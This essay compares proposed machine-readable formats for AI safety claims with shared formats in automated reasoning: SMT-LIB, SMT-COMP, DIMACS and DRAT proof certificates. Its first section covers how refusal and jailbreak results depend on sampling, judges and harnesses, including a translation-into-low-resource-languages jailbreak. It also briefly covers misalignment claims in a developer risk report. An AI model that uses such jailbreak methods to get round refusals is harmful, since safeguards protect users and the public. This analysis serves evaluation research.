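# Machine-readable formats for AI safety claims, and what shared formats did for automated reasoning

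## What is a machine-readable safety claim?

A safety claim is a statement that a given AI system has, or lacks, some property under stated conditions. "This chatbot will not explain how to make a nerve agent" is a loose example. A claim becomes machine-readable when someone writes it in a format, an agreed way of writing information in a file so that different programs can read it. At present, AI developers make most of their safety claims in prose, often in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A language model can extract the numbers from such a document in seconds, but it can't recover conditions that the document leaves out.

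Researchers in automated reasoning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to settle logical and mathematical questions, had a milder version of this problem and dealt with it by agreeing on file formats. They could then pool their test problems, hold annual competitions between their programs and, eventually, check the answers independently. Whether a similar approach could work for AI safety depends a good deal on what a safety claim contains.

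### One claim and its gaps

One example of a safety claim is "model M complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests of type C". Type C might be requests for help with illegal drugs, and M "complies" when it gives that help. Companies publish similar claims. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, reports that the company's model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations". A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around a model's refusals. To support such a claim, a developer runs an evaluation, which is a test of an AI system's abilities or behaviour. For the claim about M, the developer would send M a few hundred requests of type C and count the answers that help. AI researchers call the set of requests, together with the rule for scoring the answers, a benchmark.

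The first difficulty is identifying the model, M. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and they may sell one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) under more than one name. For example, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model may also appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places.

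A safety result can also depend on what surrounds the model's weights. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, in two setups. The first was the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer puts before the user's message). The second was the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of its system prompt. Anthropic publishes the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm. The table subtracts that from 100% to show the share that did, and adds figures for the previous model, Fable 5, as Anthropic reported them in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and again in September.

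| Model and setup | Card | Answers that facilitated harm | "Fewer than 1%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API, no system prompt | September 2026 | 5.33% | false |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | September 2026 | 0.47% | true |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | July 2026 | 1.49% | false |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | September 2026 | 0.46% | true |

The two rows for Fable 5 are the odder pair, since the model's name and the setup match and only the date of the card differs. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates", which could mean new requests, new grading or a new system prompt. Fable 5's API figure is the same in both cards, so the cause may be specific to claude.ai, but that is a guess. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores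 directly with those from earlier cards.

The phrase "harmful requests of type C" is also imprecise, because results depend on which requests are included. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) started with 390 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of refusals, and kept 296 as clearly harmful. It classed the rest as dual-use (29), breaches of policy only (33) or not harmful at all (32). A model that answered only the 32 harmless requests would have a compliance rate of 8% on the full pool and 0% on the 296. The choice of requests can also bias a comparison between models. OpenAI built one of its jailbreak tests from prompts that attacker programs had aimed at its past models, and the older models refused less often than Astra did, as OpenAI says is to be expected.

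The number of requests matters as well as the kind. If M refuses 50 out of 50 requests, its true compliance rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that bound below 1% takes 299 refusals in a row, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is less than 0.05. Refusing all 296 clearly harmful requests would therefore fall three short. These bounds also assume that the requests are a random draw from type C, which benchmark requests rarely are.

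The next item is the harness, the software that runs an evaluation. It sends the prompts, collects the outputs and computes the scores. Inspect AI and lm-eval-harness are two well-known examples. A harness has settings for the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the maximum length of an answer and the template for each request. If the harness cuts answers off after fifty words, M may never reach the harmful part. Reuel and colleagues reviewed more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting of this sort.

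The meaning of a measured rate of harmful answers depends on how many attempts the tester made. If each attempt has an independent chance p of drawing out a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that for p = 1%, this chance reaches about 60% by 90 attempts. They also tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2-7B, a small, older model with downloadable weights. With one answer to each plain request, the model scored zero compliance under all three of their scoring methods. They then sampled 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged and no jailbreak, and gave each request a single verdict. Compliance was 100% by one scoring method and 50% by another. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 100% surely overstates the danger. Still, a claim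 of "fewer than 1%" would have fit the results from one answer per request and been badly wrong for a hundred.

The gap between 100% and 50% comes from the choice of judge. The higher figure comes from keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. The lower comes from a second language model, Qwen3, following written scoring instructions. The two methods' results differed far more for a jailbreak that translates the request into Zulu, Hmong or another language with little training data, then translates the answer back. Of 150 cases, keyword matching counted 144 as successes and the Qwen3 judge counted 4. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker.

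Human-written definitions of "complies" differ too. *RAS* (2026) instructs its judge model to mark an answer as compliant if it holds "content that can directly assist with or resolve the request", and as non-compliant if it offers only relevant material that cannot. Anthropic grades more strictly on purpose. In one of its examples, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's evaluation flagged many answers of this kind for their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use. A reader also can't get the compliance rate by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because some responses are neither successful harmful help nor explicit refusals. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), DrugAgent, a program built around a language model, did neither in most cases, giving successful harmful help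 in 1.3% on average and explicitly refusing in only 8.7%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many published comparisons of attack success rates are "apples-to-oranges". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists what an outsider would need to evaluate a claim like "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts": the prompt set, the judge's protocol, a version identifier and the scoring rubric. The list is reasonable, but it omits the number of attempts and the harness settings.

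### Syntax, semantics and certificates

Suppose the developer of M puts all this in a file. The file's uses then depend on how much the format specifies.

At a minimum, a format defines syntax, which determines which files are well formed. Formats commonly do this with a schema, a machine-checkable description of which fields a file must contain and what type each has. For example, a schema might require a field for the compliance rate and reject any file where that field holds a word instead of a number. Programs can then load a thousand such files without a person retyping anything.

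A format's semantics define exactly what a well-formed file means. In logic, for example, a SAT (short for "satisfiability") problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" is satisfiable because it is true when p is true and q is false, while "p and not p" is unsatisfiable. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends the problem to formulas with numbers, arrays and other data. A solver is a program that takes a formula of either kind and returns "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown". The formula "x > 3 and x < 4" is unsatisfiable if x must be a whole number, but satisfiable if x can be a fraction, such as 3.5. Two solvers could both read the file without error and return opposite answers, unless the format requires the writer to declare what kind of number x is.

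A certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and can be checked by a separate program. When a solver returns "satisfiable" for the formula in p and q, it can also output the assignment "p true, q false". A checker, usually a small program, puts those values into the formula and accepts or rejects the certificate. Nobody then has to trust the solver, which may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code. An "unsatisfiable" answer needs a longer kind of certificate, because no single assignment can prove it.

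A format can offer syntax without semantics or certificates, and formats for safety claims are likely to fail this way. A file giving M's compliance rate as 0.0047 would satisfy the schema above, but readers could disagree about whether the figure covers a single attempt per request or the worst of a hundred, and whether it applies to the bare model or the consumer product. Fields for each of these conditions, with agreed definitions, would give the file a semantics, but readers would still have only the developer's word for the figure. If the developer attached every request, answer and verdict, a checker could recount them and confirm the figure, but this would certify little more than the arithmetic. The recount could not establish that the verdicts were correct or that the answers came from M. Showing that the answers came from M requires something like an attestation, which is a signed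 statement, from a person or from hardware, that a given program was run on given inputs.

### The comparison with automated reasoning

A common format let solver developers build a problem library, a shared collection of problem files that anyone may download and run. (In this field "benchmark" means one such file, whereas in AI it means the whole set of tasks with its scoring rule.) They could also hold competitions, in which the organisers run everybody's solvers on the same files and publish the ranking. For SMT, the format and the library are both called SMT-LIB, and the yearly competition is SMT-COMP. The founders expected common standards and a common library to make solvers easier to compare and so advance the field, as had happened in neighbouring areas. The SMT-LIB website now describes those expectations as "largely met", though this is the initiative's own assessment. A known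 hazard is overfitting to the benchmarks, where solvers improve on the test problems without improving equally on the problems they stand for.

The hypothesis is that shared formats could help AI safety in the same way, by making developers' claims comparable and letting outsiders check them. The files would also have to accommodate safety cases and audits. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this structure in its treatment of misalignment, meaning a model's acting on aims its developers did not intend. It makes eight numbered claims, and the third, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", has four numbered sub-claims, one of them about experience with earlier models. An audit is an examination of a developer's claims by someone outside the developer's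 own team. For the example claim, an auditor might obtain the requests, run them on M again and have different people judge the answers. Outside firms already do some testing of this sort. For example, 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 to probe its cyber safeguards, but Anthropic ran most of that model's evaluations in-house.

The comparison is limited because a formula has a mathematically correct answer (no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4, for example), while "safe" usually has none. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as that a model scores X% on some benchmark, from normative ones, such as that it is safe enough or that its developer has adequately reduced the risk. "Fewer than 1%" looks descriptive. If the version, requests, harness, attempts and judge are all fixed, it is close to a plain fact about a test, apart from the randomness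 in the model's answers. But somebody had to decide that advice on safer injection counts as compliance, and somebody has to decide whether 1% is low enough, which it may well be for insults and presumably is not for nerve agents. A format can record who made those decisions and what they decided, but no checker can determine whether they decided well.

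## How did SMT-LIB become the common language of its field?

When SMT researchers started the SMT-LIB initiative in 2003, they had two examples to copy. Researchers in SAT and in theorem proving had each settled on a file format, collected problems in it and held competitions.

### The models: DIMACS and TPTP

The first SAT competition took place in Paderborn in 1992. The second came a year later, during a programming challenge at DIMACS, a research centre based at Rutgers University. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues recount in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that the input format of that challenge became the standard one for SAT solvers. In it, the formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" takes three lines:

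```
p cnf 2 2
1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The "p" on the first line stands for "problem", not the variable p. The rest of the line gives the layout of the formula (conjunctive normal form, an "and" of several "or" clauses), the number of variables and the number of clauses. Each later line is one clause, in which 1 stands for p, 2 for q, a minus sign for "not" and 0 for the end of the clause. A programmer can write a parser, the part of a program that reads the format, in about an hour. There is little room for disagreement about what a formula means, since every variable is either true or false.

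Theorem-proving researchers had TPTP ("Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers"), a library of problems in first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to true/false logic. Geoff Sutcliffe curates it, and the field has held a competition, CASC, since 1996. The SMT researchers modelled their library on TPTP and followed CASC in running their own competition, SMT-COMP, live during a conference, according to *6 Years of SMT-COMP* (2013), a review by Barrett, Deters and colleagues, who organised the first six editions. SMT-LIB's maintainers wanted as many problems as they could get, whereas TPTP's curators admit relatively few, and its release 9.2.1 holds 26,264.

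### A small file, first with integers and then with reals

A format for SMT has to pin down more than true and false, including every operation on numbers, arrays and bit-vectors (the fixed-width integers that computers use). The following file, a close relative of the example with x in the previous section, states that x is greater than 2 and less than 3:

```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-fun x () Int)
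(assert (> x 2))
(assert (< x 3))
(check-sat)
```

The first line names a logic, which in SMT-LIB means a set of data types and operations, together with limits on how formulas may combine them. QF_LIA stands for "quantifier-free linear integer arithmetic", which means formulas can't use "every" or "some" and can't multiply one variable by another. The second line introduces x as an integer. The brackets are empty because SMT-LIB treats a variable as a function with no arguments. The two "assert" lines are the constraints, and "check-sat" is the request for an answer.

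A solver prints "unsat". To pose the question for real numbers, the writer replaces Int with Real and QF_LIA with QF_LRA. The answer is then "sat", with x = 2.5 as one solution. The text of the constraints is the same in both files, but the 2 and the 3 denote integers in the first and reals in the second. The writer has to make both changes. If Real appears in a QF_LIA file, a strict checker reports an error, because that logic has no type of that name.

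Solver developers can also tell from the logic which methods are sufficient. For QF_LRA, a solver can use the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities, which finds a value such as 2.5. For QF_LIA it can start the same way, but on reaching 2.5 it has to split the problem into the cases x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3. Each case contradicts one of the constraints, so the answer is "unsat". A team that has implemented simplex but not case splitting can support QF_LRA without supporting QF_LIA. For many years SMT-COMP had a separate division for each logic, so such a team could still win a division.

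A formula with declared types can still misrepresent the program it models. Every SMT-LIB function has to return some value for every input, and the standard doesn't specify the value of 1/0. As *An End-to-End Theory for Compositional Symbolic Execution* (Tamil Kumaran, Lööw and Gardner, 2026) points out, a solver may therefore take 1/0 to be 42 and return "sat" where the program would have stopped with an error. The paper describes a similar problem with types. If a programmer models a 256-bit unsigned integer as an Int, the solver can return −1, which is a valid Int that the program's variable can never hold.

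Disputes over such points lasted well into the format's second decade. *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (Weber, Conchon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the SMT-COMP organisers excluded 11,966 problems in 2015 and 2016, about 6% of the library's single-query problems, because people were still debating the exact meaning of operations such as bit-vector division. The standard has also contained plain errors. SMT-LIB's *News* page records a June 2011 correction to a bit-vector remainder operation, whose definition was wrong whenever the divisor was negative and divided the other number exactly.

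One reason is that the standard is a prose document, with one PDF per revision. Onderka, Biere and Böving (2026) note in *Blazing-Fast SMT-LIB Parsing for Rust and Lean* that it has no official formalisation. Tamil Kumaran and colleagues have now written the first line-by-line version of SMT-LIB 2.7 in Rocq, a program that checks definitions and proofs mechanically. That came 22 years after version 1.0, so a field can evidently make a lot of progress with careful but informal semantics.

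### Twelve solvers in a year

The maintainers published version 1.0 of the SMT-LIB format on 26 July 2004. No solver could read it yet, and the library held no problems. A day later, the project's website had a section about a competition. The first problems went up in April 2005. That summer, 12 solvers entered the first SMT-COMP at a conference in Edinburgh, with 1,360 problems available (1,352 according to Weber and colleagues). Barrett and colleagues recall several rounds of spontaneous applause when the organisers presented these numbers.

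The library held 42,167 problems by 2006, 93,480 by 2010 and 347,011 by 2018. The 2025 release has 495,180, according to Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*.

These counts overstate how varied the problems are. One software verification tool can generate thousands of similar files, and a single division accounted for 26,511 of the 42,167 problems in 2006. Schurr and colleagues count 287 families, groups of problems that usually share an origin, which is probably a better guide to how many different uses the library covers. The number of competitors stayed between 9 and 13 from 2005 to 2010, the years of fastest growth.

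Barrett and colleagues attribute the quick adoption to two incentives, one for each side of the field. Developers who wanted to enter a solver in the competition first had to write a parser for the format, which the organisers call a "moderate but non-negligible" effort. SVC, an older system from Stanford, got an SMT-LIB parser in time for the 2005 competition. Before then, researchers had only a few hundred problems between them, in more than one language.

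Translating problems into the format is laborious, and researchers tend to neglect such work, but people who used solvers had a reason to do it. Any problems they submitted would be in the next year's competition, and developers from a dozen teams would spend the months before it making their solvers fast on those problems, at no charge to the submitters.

The second incentive still works. *Table-based Quantifier Elimination* (2026) searched the 2025 library for problems that would benefit from a new preprocessing tool and found none, so it translated five from neighbouring fields and submitted them for the 2026 release. Without the tool, the well-known solvers Z3 and cvc5 both failed to finish within a minute on four of the five. If the maintainers accept these problems, other teams will have a public target on which the leading solvers do badly.

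New problems used to come out about a month before the deadline for solvers. To give developers more time, the competition will use the previous year's release starting in 2026, as Schurr (2026) explains in *Call for Benchmarks 2026*.

Entering the field has also become easier. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), Janota and Olšák had an AI coding agent write a complete solver for one logic without any human-written code, and the solver was competitive on SMT-LIB problems.

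Neither incentive came from the format. For its first nine months, SMT-LIB was a document with some sample declarations, and without those incentives it might have stayed one. Anyone proposing a format for AI safety claims has to find a comparable incentive for developers to fill in the files.

### One algorithm and its imitators

Solver progress has to be measured separately from adoption. Barrett and colleagues did this by running the winner of each year's QF_LRA division, six in all, on the same machines. They used the 202 problems from the 2009 competition and allowed 30 minutes per problem.

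| Year won | Solver | Solved, of 202 | Wrong answers | Total time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Simplics | 166 | 2 | 10,121 s |
| 2006 | Yices 1.0 | 183 | 0 | 2,555 s |
| 2007 | Yices 1.0.10 | 183 | 0 | 2,590 s |
| 2008 | Yices 2 (prototype) | 186 | 0 | 4,587 s |
| 2009 | Yices 2 (later prototype) | 185 | 0 | 3,311 s |
| 2010 | MathSAT 5 | 185 | 0 | 4,568 s |

The best result is 20 problems above that of the 2005 winner. The 2006 winner had already made 17 of those 20 gains, in about a quarter of the 2005 winner's time. The organisers attribute this to a new algorithm for linear arithmetic, based on the simplex method, which Yices 1.0 introduced and most rivals then adopted. They describe the same pattern elsewhere, with one solver introducing a key idea, others copying it and only small gains in that division afterwards. They date similar jumps to 2007 for formulas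 with quantifiers, 2008 for bit-vectors and 2010 for linear integer arithmetic.

The count levelled off after 2006 partly because 183 problems had been solved and only 19 were left, which may have been very hard. The count also doesn't reflect gains in speed. The 2009 winner solved many moderately easy problems almost instantly that had taken its predecessor noticeably longer. Solvers can now handle nearly all the problems in the division. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026), which presents an AI-written solver for QF_LRA, compares five solver configurations on the 519 problems selected for SMT-COMP 2026. With 20 minutes per problem, the five together solved all but 8.

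### Format, competition or ideas?

The rerun is weak evidence that the competition caused the improvement. Bruno Dutertre and Leonardo de Moura wrote both the 2005 and 2006 winners, so the big jump came from two people replacing their own solver, which they might well have done without a contest. The winning solver, Yices, was closed source, so rivals learned the method from a paper that Dutertre and de Moura published. The competition may have shown everyone which paper to read, which could be quite valuable but is hard to measure.

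In SAT, the influence ran at least partly in the other direction, from new solving ideas to competitions. No SAT competition took place between 1996 and 2002, though the DIMACS format stayed in use. Järvisalo and colleagues describe the restart in 2002 as a consequence of two new kinds of solver, one of them Chaff, an early efficient version of the method that has dominated since. They also say that the later competitions contributed significantly to fast progress, and note that many solvers crashed or gave wrong answers in 2002, while solvers now hardly ever crash.

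The case for the competition is stronger on adoption. The dates fit, the entry rule gives a plausible mechanism, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that the format would have spread so quickly without the competition. They are judging their own work, though. All five organised SMT-COMP, two also helped to run SMT-LIB, and some had solvers in the contest, which the rules allowed. They admit that the competition did very little to win recognition for the people who build solvers, and that it may have led researchers to drop promising techniques that couldn't beat highly optimised tools in the short run. They also claim less about solver quality than about adoption, and write that nobody need find "a direct causal connection" to appreciate the competition's role.

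Every similar field also had a competition, so none can serve as a control. However, a new test of pairing a shared format with a competition has just begun. SV-LIB, a new format for software verification, extends SMT-LIB 2.7, and its creators have entered it in an existing competition. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports 254 tasks and 3 verifiers for it. That is a slower start than SMT-LIB's 12 solvers, probably in part because a dozen SMT teams already had working solvers in 2005 and only needed a parser.

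In the rerun, the common format let the organisers test six solvers from different years on the same 202 files and so measure five years of progress. Without it, they would have had to translate every problem for each solver and then justify the translations.

### Twenty years of upkeep

The organisers had to change the competition's rules almost at once. From 2005 to 2010, a correct answer earned one point. In 2005 a solver lost 8 points for answering "unsat" on a satisfiable problem and 4 for the opposite error, a choice that Barrett and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". After complaints, the organisers made both penalties 8 points. From 2006 they also disqualified any solver with more than three wrong answers in a division.

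In 2008, a newcomer, Alt-Ergo, was disqualified under that rule. Its developers had assumed that the organisers would treat "sat" as meaning "unknown" on formulas with quantifiers. They fixed the mistake quickly, but the website still listed their solver as disqualified. The organisers dropped the rule the next year because they feared it would scare off new entrants.

Later organisers changed the value of a correct answer too. From 2016, as Weber and colleagues report, they weighted each problem in the main track according to the size of its family, so that large families would not dominate a division. In 2017 they settled on a different penalty for the overall ranking across divisions. A solver gets one unit of credit, scaled by the size of the division, for solving everything in it, and loses four units for any wrong answer there. If a solver can solve the whole division but has a probability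 p of giving a wrong answer because of a bug, its expected score is (1 − p) − 4p, which is positive as long as p is below 20%. The organisers chose the penalty to balance correctness against the risk of stifling innovation, so it effectively sets how much doubt developers can have about their solver and still enter it.

Under the 2026 competition rules, a solver that builds on another team's work can win a division only if it improves on the original's score by at least 10%, and its authors must publish their source code (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

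The files also need maintenance. Each has a header that gives its source, licence, category and status, which is the correct answer if it is known. The category "industrial" covers any problem that came from application software, though most of these problems come from universities. The competition checks solvers' answers against the statuses, many of which the maintainers filled in from the competition's own results. For the 2018 release, they updated 18,739 unknown statuses based on the answers of two or more solvers from the previous year. Two solvers can share a bug, and the organisers have had to revise some statuses. SMT-COMP's *Selected Benchmarks* page for 2008 mentions some that changed after new evidence cast doubt on them.

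For a long time, it was also hard to check whether a file was well formed. Onderka and colleagues note that it is fairly easy to write a parser for the standard problems but hard to write one that covers the whole specification. The leading solvers all use their own parsers, and some accept commands that aren't in the standard. The field now treats Dolmen, a separate program, as the reference parser and type checker. Dolmen would catch the mismatch between Real and QF_LIA described above, and the maintainers record whether it accepts each problem. Dolmen's author presented it at the SMT workshop in 2021, when the library was already 16 years old.

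The field preserved its results much less carefully than its problems. The competition's organisers published the first two years' results as web pages and kept the next six years' in a database. They used two slightly different table layouts from 2013 to 2017, and have used JSON, a general-purpose data format, since 2018. A server migration later took the results for 2007 to 2012 offline. Schurr and colleagues recovered them from a backup for a new database of all past competitions, released in July 2025. Matching old results to current problems was difficult because maintainers had renamed, reclassified or deleted files. For 2014, the team had to discard 11% of the results. SMT-LIB had no standard way to identify a problem across releases, and the AI evaluations in the previous section have much the same difficulty identifying models and test sets.

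The library has moved several times. In 2014 the maintainers put it on StarExec, a computing service at the University of Iowa that also hosted the SMT-COMP competition. They moved the main copy to another server in 2017 and to Zenodo, a public research archive, by 2024. StarExec has since shut down. SMT-COMP now runs on 168 machines belonging to a laboratory at LMU Munich. The organisers thank the laboratory for its kindness, so the arrangement seems to depend on goodwill.

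The library's size also causes problems. The 2025 competition used 9.98 years of processor time, which left the organisers little time to check results before the workshop. For 2026 they reduced the number of problems selected. A logic with n problems, where n is more than 1,000, now contributes 500 + (n − 1,000)/10 of them, so one with 50,000 contributes 5,400. When Schurr (2025) announced the results database in *New Release*, François Bobot, another maintainer, replied that just working out each problem's status and number of queries had taken noticeable download time, disk space and computing time every year.

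SMT-COMP 2026 was the competition's 21st edition, and the SMT Workshop's *Program* lists the presentation of its results for 25 July. The library's maintainers set a 25 June deadline for contributions to the 2026 release and aimed to publish it around the time of the workshop. Onderka and colleagues, writing in November, still took their sample from the 2025 release.

The next large job is version 3 of the language, which Schurr and colleagues describe as substantially different from the current one. Moving from version 1 to version 2 in 2010 meant converting the whole library, which then held fewer than 100,000 problems, and the maintainers warned at the time that they were still checking whether the converted files conformed to the standard. The library is now five times larger, and the competition's 2026 rules still specify version 2.6, which dates from 2017, rather than the latest version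 2 syntax.

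## How can an answer be checked without trusting the program that gave it?

SMT-LIB's maintainers recorded many of the library's answers as correct because solvers agreed on them, but two solvers can share a bug. A certificate lets someone check an answer without a second solver.

For a "satisfiable" answer, the certificate is the solution itself, and the checker only has to find one true literal (a variable or its negation) in each clause. An "unsatisfiable" answer is a claim about every possible assignment, and n variables have 2^n of those. With 300 variables, there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to check one by one, so the solver has to supply a proof.

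### A two-line proof

A small example has two variables, a and b, and four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each clause rules out one of the four assignments (clause 1 rules out "both false", for instance), so none is left. In the DIMACS format, with 1 for a and 2 for b, the file is:

```
p cnf 2 4
1 2 0
1 -2 0
-1 2 0
-1 -2 0
```

The simplest proof format in wide use is RUP, short for "reverse unit propagation". A RUP proof is a list of new clauses, and the checker tests each one before adding it to the formula. Two lines are enough here:

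```
1 0
0
```

The first line is the clause "a". The second is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. If a formula implies the empty clause, the formula is contradictory.

To test a clause, the checker assumes that the clause is false and then applies unit propagation, the rule that when all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows from the formula. For the clause "a", the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true and clause 2 forces b to be false, so the checker adds "a" as clause 5. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, but clause 5 already makes a true. Clause 3 then forces b to be true and clause 4 forces b to be false, so the checker accepts the proof.

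A file with only the second line would fail because, without clause 5, every clause has two undecided literals and unit propagation can't start. The checker doesn't guess values or look for missing steps, so the solver has to write down the intermediate clauses.

The solver already has the clauses needed for the proof. A modern SAT solver guesses values and propagates until it reaches a contradiction, then learns a new clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT*, a page of instructions for entrants, points out that the learned clauses form a RUP proof if the solver lists them in the order it learned them. In the example, a solver might guess that a is false, reach the contradiction over b and learn the clause "a". The solver's developer mostly has to make it print such clauses to a file.

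### What DRAT adds

A solver learns thousands of clauses a second and soon discards most of them. A checker that kept them all would get slower and slower, so a later format, DRUP, added deletions. After the clause "a", for example, the line `d 1 2 0` would delete clause 1, which is now redundant. The checker doesn't have to test deletions because, as *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) notes, they trivially preserve satisfiability: removing a constraint can't destroy a solution.

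Some solving techniques also add clauses that don't follow from the formula. Suppose the whole formula is "a or b". The clause "a" doesn't follow, since a could be false and b true. Adding it is still harmless, because no clause contains "not a", so any solution remains a solution if a is switched to true.

DRAT, the format that became standard, allows such steps under a condition called RAT ("resolution asymmetric tautology"). Let C be the new clause and l one of its literals. For every existing clause D that contains "not l", the checker combines C with the rest of D and runs the RUP test on the result. If every combined clause passes, adding C may remove some solutions but can't remove all of them.

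With this rule, a solver can introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable x that stands for "a and b". Three clauses define it: "x or not a or not b", "not x or a" and "not x or b". The first passes on the literal x because no clause contains "not x" yet. The second passes because only the first clause contains x, and combining the two gives a clause with both "a" and "not a", which can't be false. The third passes for the same reason, with b in place of a. RUP can't justify such definitions in general, because a formula that doesn't contain x implies nothing about it.

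### Wrong answers from winning solvers

By 2010, solver developers had good reason to want proofs. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) tested solvers by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of random inputs. Their three generators each produced 10,000 formulas, mostly easy, so that they could test many in an hour.

Of the 13 solvers they tested from the 2007 SAT competition, 6 had defects, and 5 of those gave wrong verdicts. The six included RSat and PicoSAT, which had come first and second in the industrial category. Biere himself wrote PicoSAT. Another, MiraXTv3, ran on several processor cores and could return either verdict for the same formula, depending on timing. Of the 16 solvers from the 2009 competition, 3 had defects. None gave a wrong verdict, but one sometimes output a "solution" that didn't satisfy the formula.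 Fleury (2024), in *SAT solvers*, overstates these results by summarising the paper as finding that nearly all SAT solvers were buggy.

SMT solvers had similar trouble. Barrett (2009) told the SMT-LIB mailing list, in *New SMT debugging tools available*, that Brummayer and Biere had found "an impressive number of bugs" in the solvers by fuzzing. Barrett added that many developers had already vowed never to release a new version without running the fuzzer first.

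Fuzzing can miss wrong answers that checking a certificate would catch. Brummayer and colleagues could show that an "unsatisfiable" verdict was wrong if another solver found a valid solution. When every solver answered "unsatisfiable", the researchers checked no further, because they thought it highly unlikely that all the solvers were wrong. They were probably right, but a proof would have made that assumption unnecessary.

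Another remedy is to prove the solver itself correct. Fleury has done this for a SAT solver called IsaSAT, but the work takes a long time, and the result is slower than the best ordinary solvers. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues (2025) argue for certifying each answer instead in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, a report on an expert seminar. A bug in the solver doesn't matter for a given answer if that answer is right and its proof passes the check. The checker can also catch errors caused by a hardware fault while a correct solver is running.

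A proof also makes an answer auditable. Anyone can keep the problem, the answer and the proof, and a third party can check them years later without access to the solver. An auditor would like to check an AI company's claims the same way when the company won't share its model.

### Proofs become an entry requirement

The SAT Competition began requiring proofs in 2013, in special certified tracks, and at first supported several formats. Some were for resolution, a method in which each step combines two clauses, as when "a or b" and "a or not b" give "a". Resolution proofs are very easy to check because they spell out every combination. But according to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014), all the 2013 participants chose formats based on RUP, and in 2014 the organisers supported only DRAT. A later edition of the page says that resolution proofs were too complicated to produce and took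 up too much space. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) adds that resolution steps are a poor fit for some important solving techniques.

*Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) reports that proofs became mandatory in the competition's main track in 2016. A single invalid certificate disqualifies a solver from that track, according to *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues).

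So the format that became standard was one that solver developers could support with little work, much as SMT-LIB had spread because entrants only needed to write a parser. The checker does more work instead, because it has to redo the propagation for each clause. Fleury notes that checking a DRAT proof sometimes takes longer than solving the problem.

Proofs can also be very large. In 2014 a few runs produced proofs of more than 100 GB, which was the limit of the local storage, and the organisers later introduced a binary version of the format that takes about a third of the space. At the 2025 seminar, a panel moderator asked Marijn Heule, one of DRAT's designers, whether the point was to create terabyte-size proofs that nobody can understand. Heule answered that proofs had been a success despite their size, thanks to trimming, in which a program removes the steps that the final contradiction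 doesn't depend on. He also wanted more work on finding small certificates. For example, you can prove that a network has no six points that all connect to each other by colouring its points with five colours so that no two connected points match.

Mandatory proofs also left a large gap. Most applications use a SAT solver incrementally, asking a series of related questions and adding temporary assumptions to some of them. A formula can then be satisfiable even though none of its solutions fits the assumptions, and the usual formats have no clear way to certify that. In 2024, eight years after proofs became compulsory in the main track, Fazekas and colleagues proposed a format that records every question with its answer and evidence.

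### Who checks the checker?

The standard DRAT checker, DRAT-trim, doesn't follow the definition of DRAT. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (2016) states openly that the program ignores deletions of unit clauses (clauses with a single literal), because this makes it simpler and faster. An extra line in the two-line proof illustrates the difference:

```
1 0
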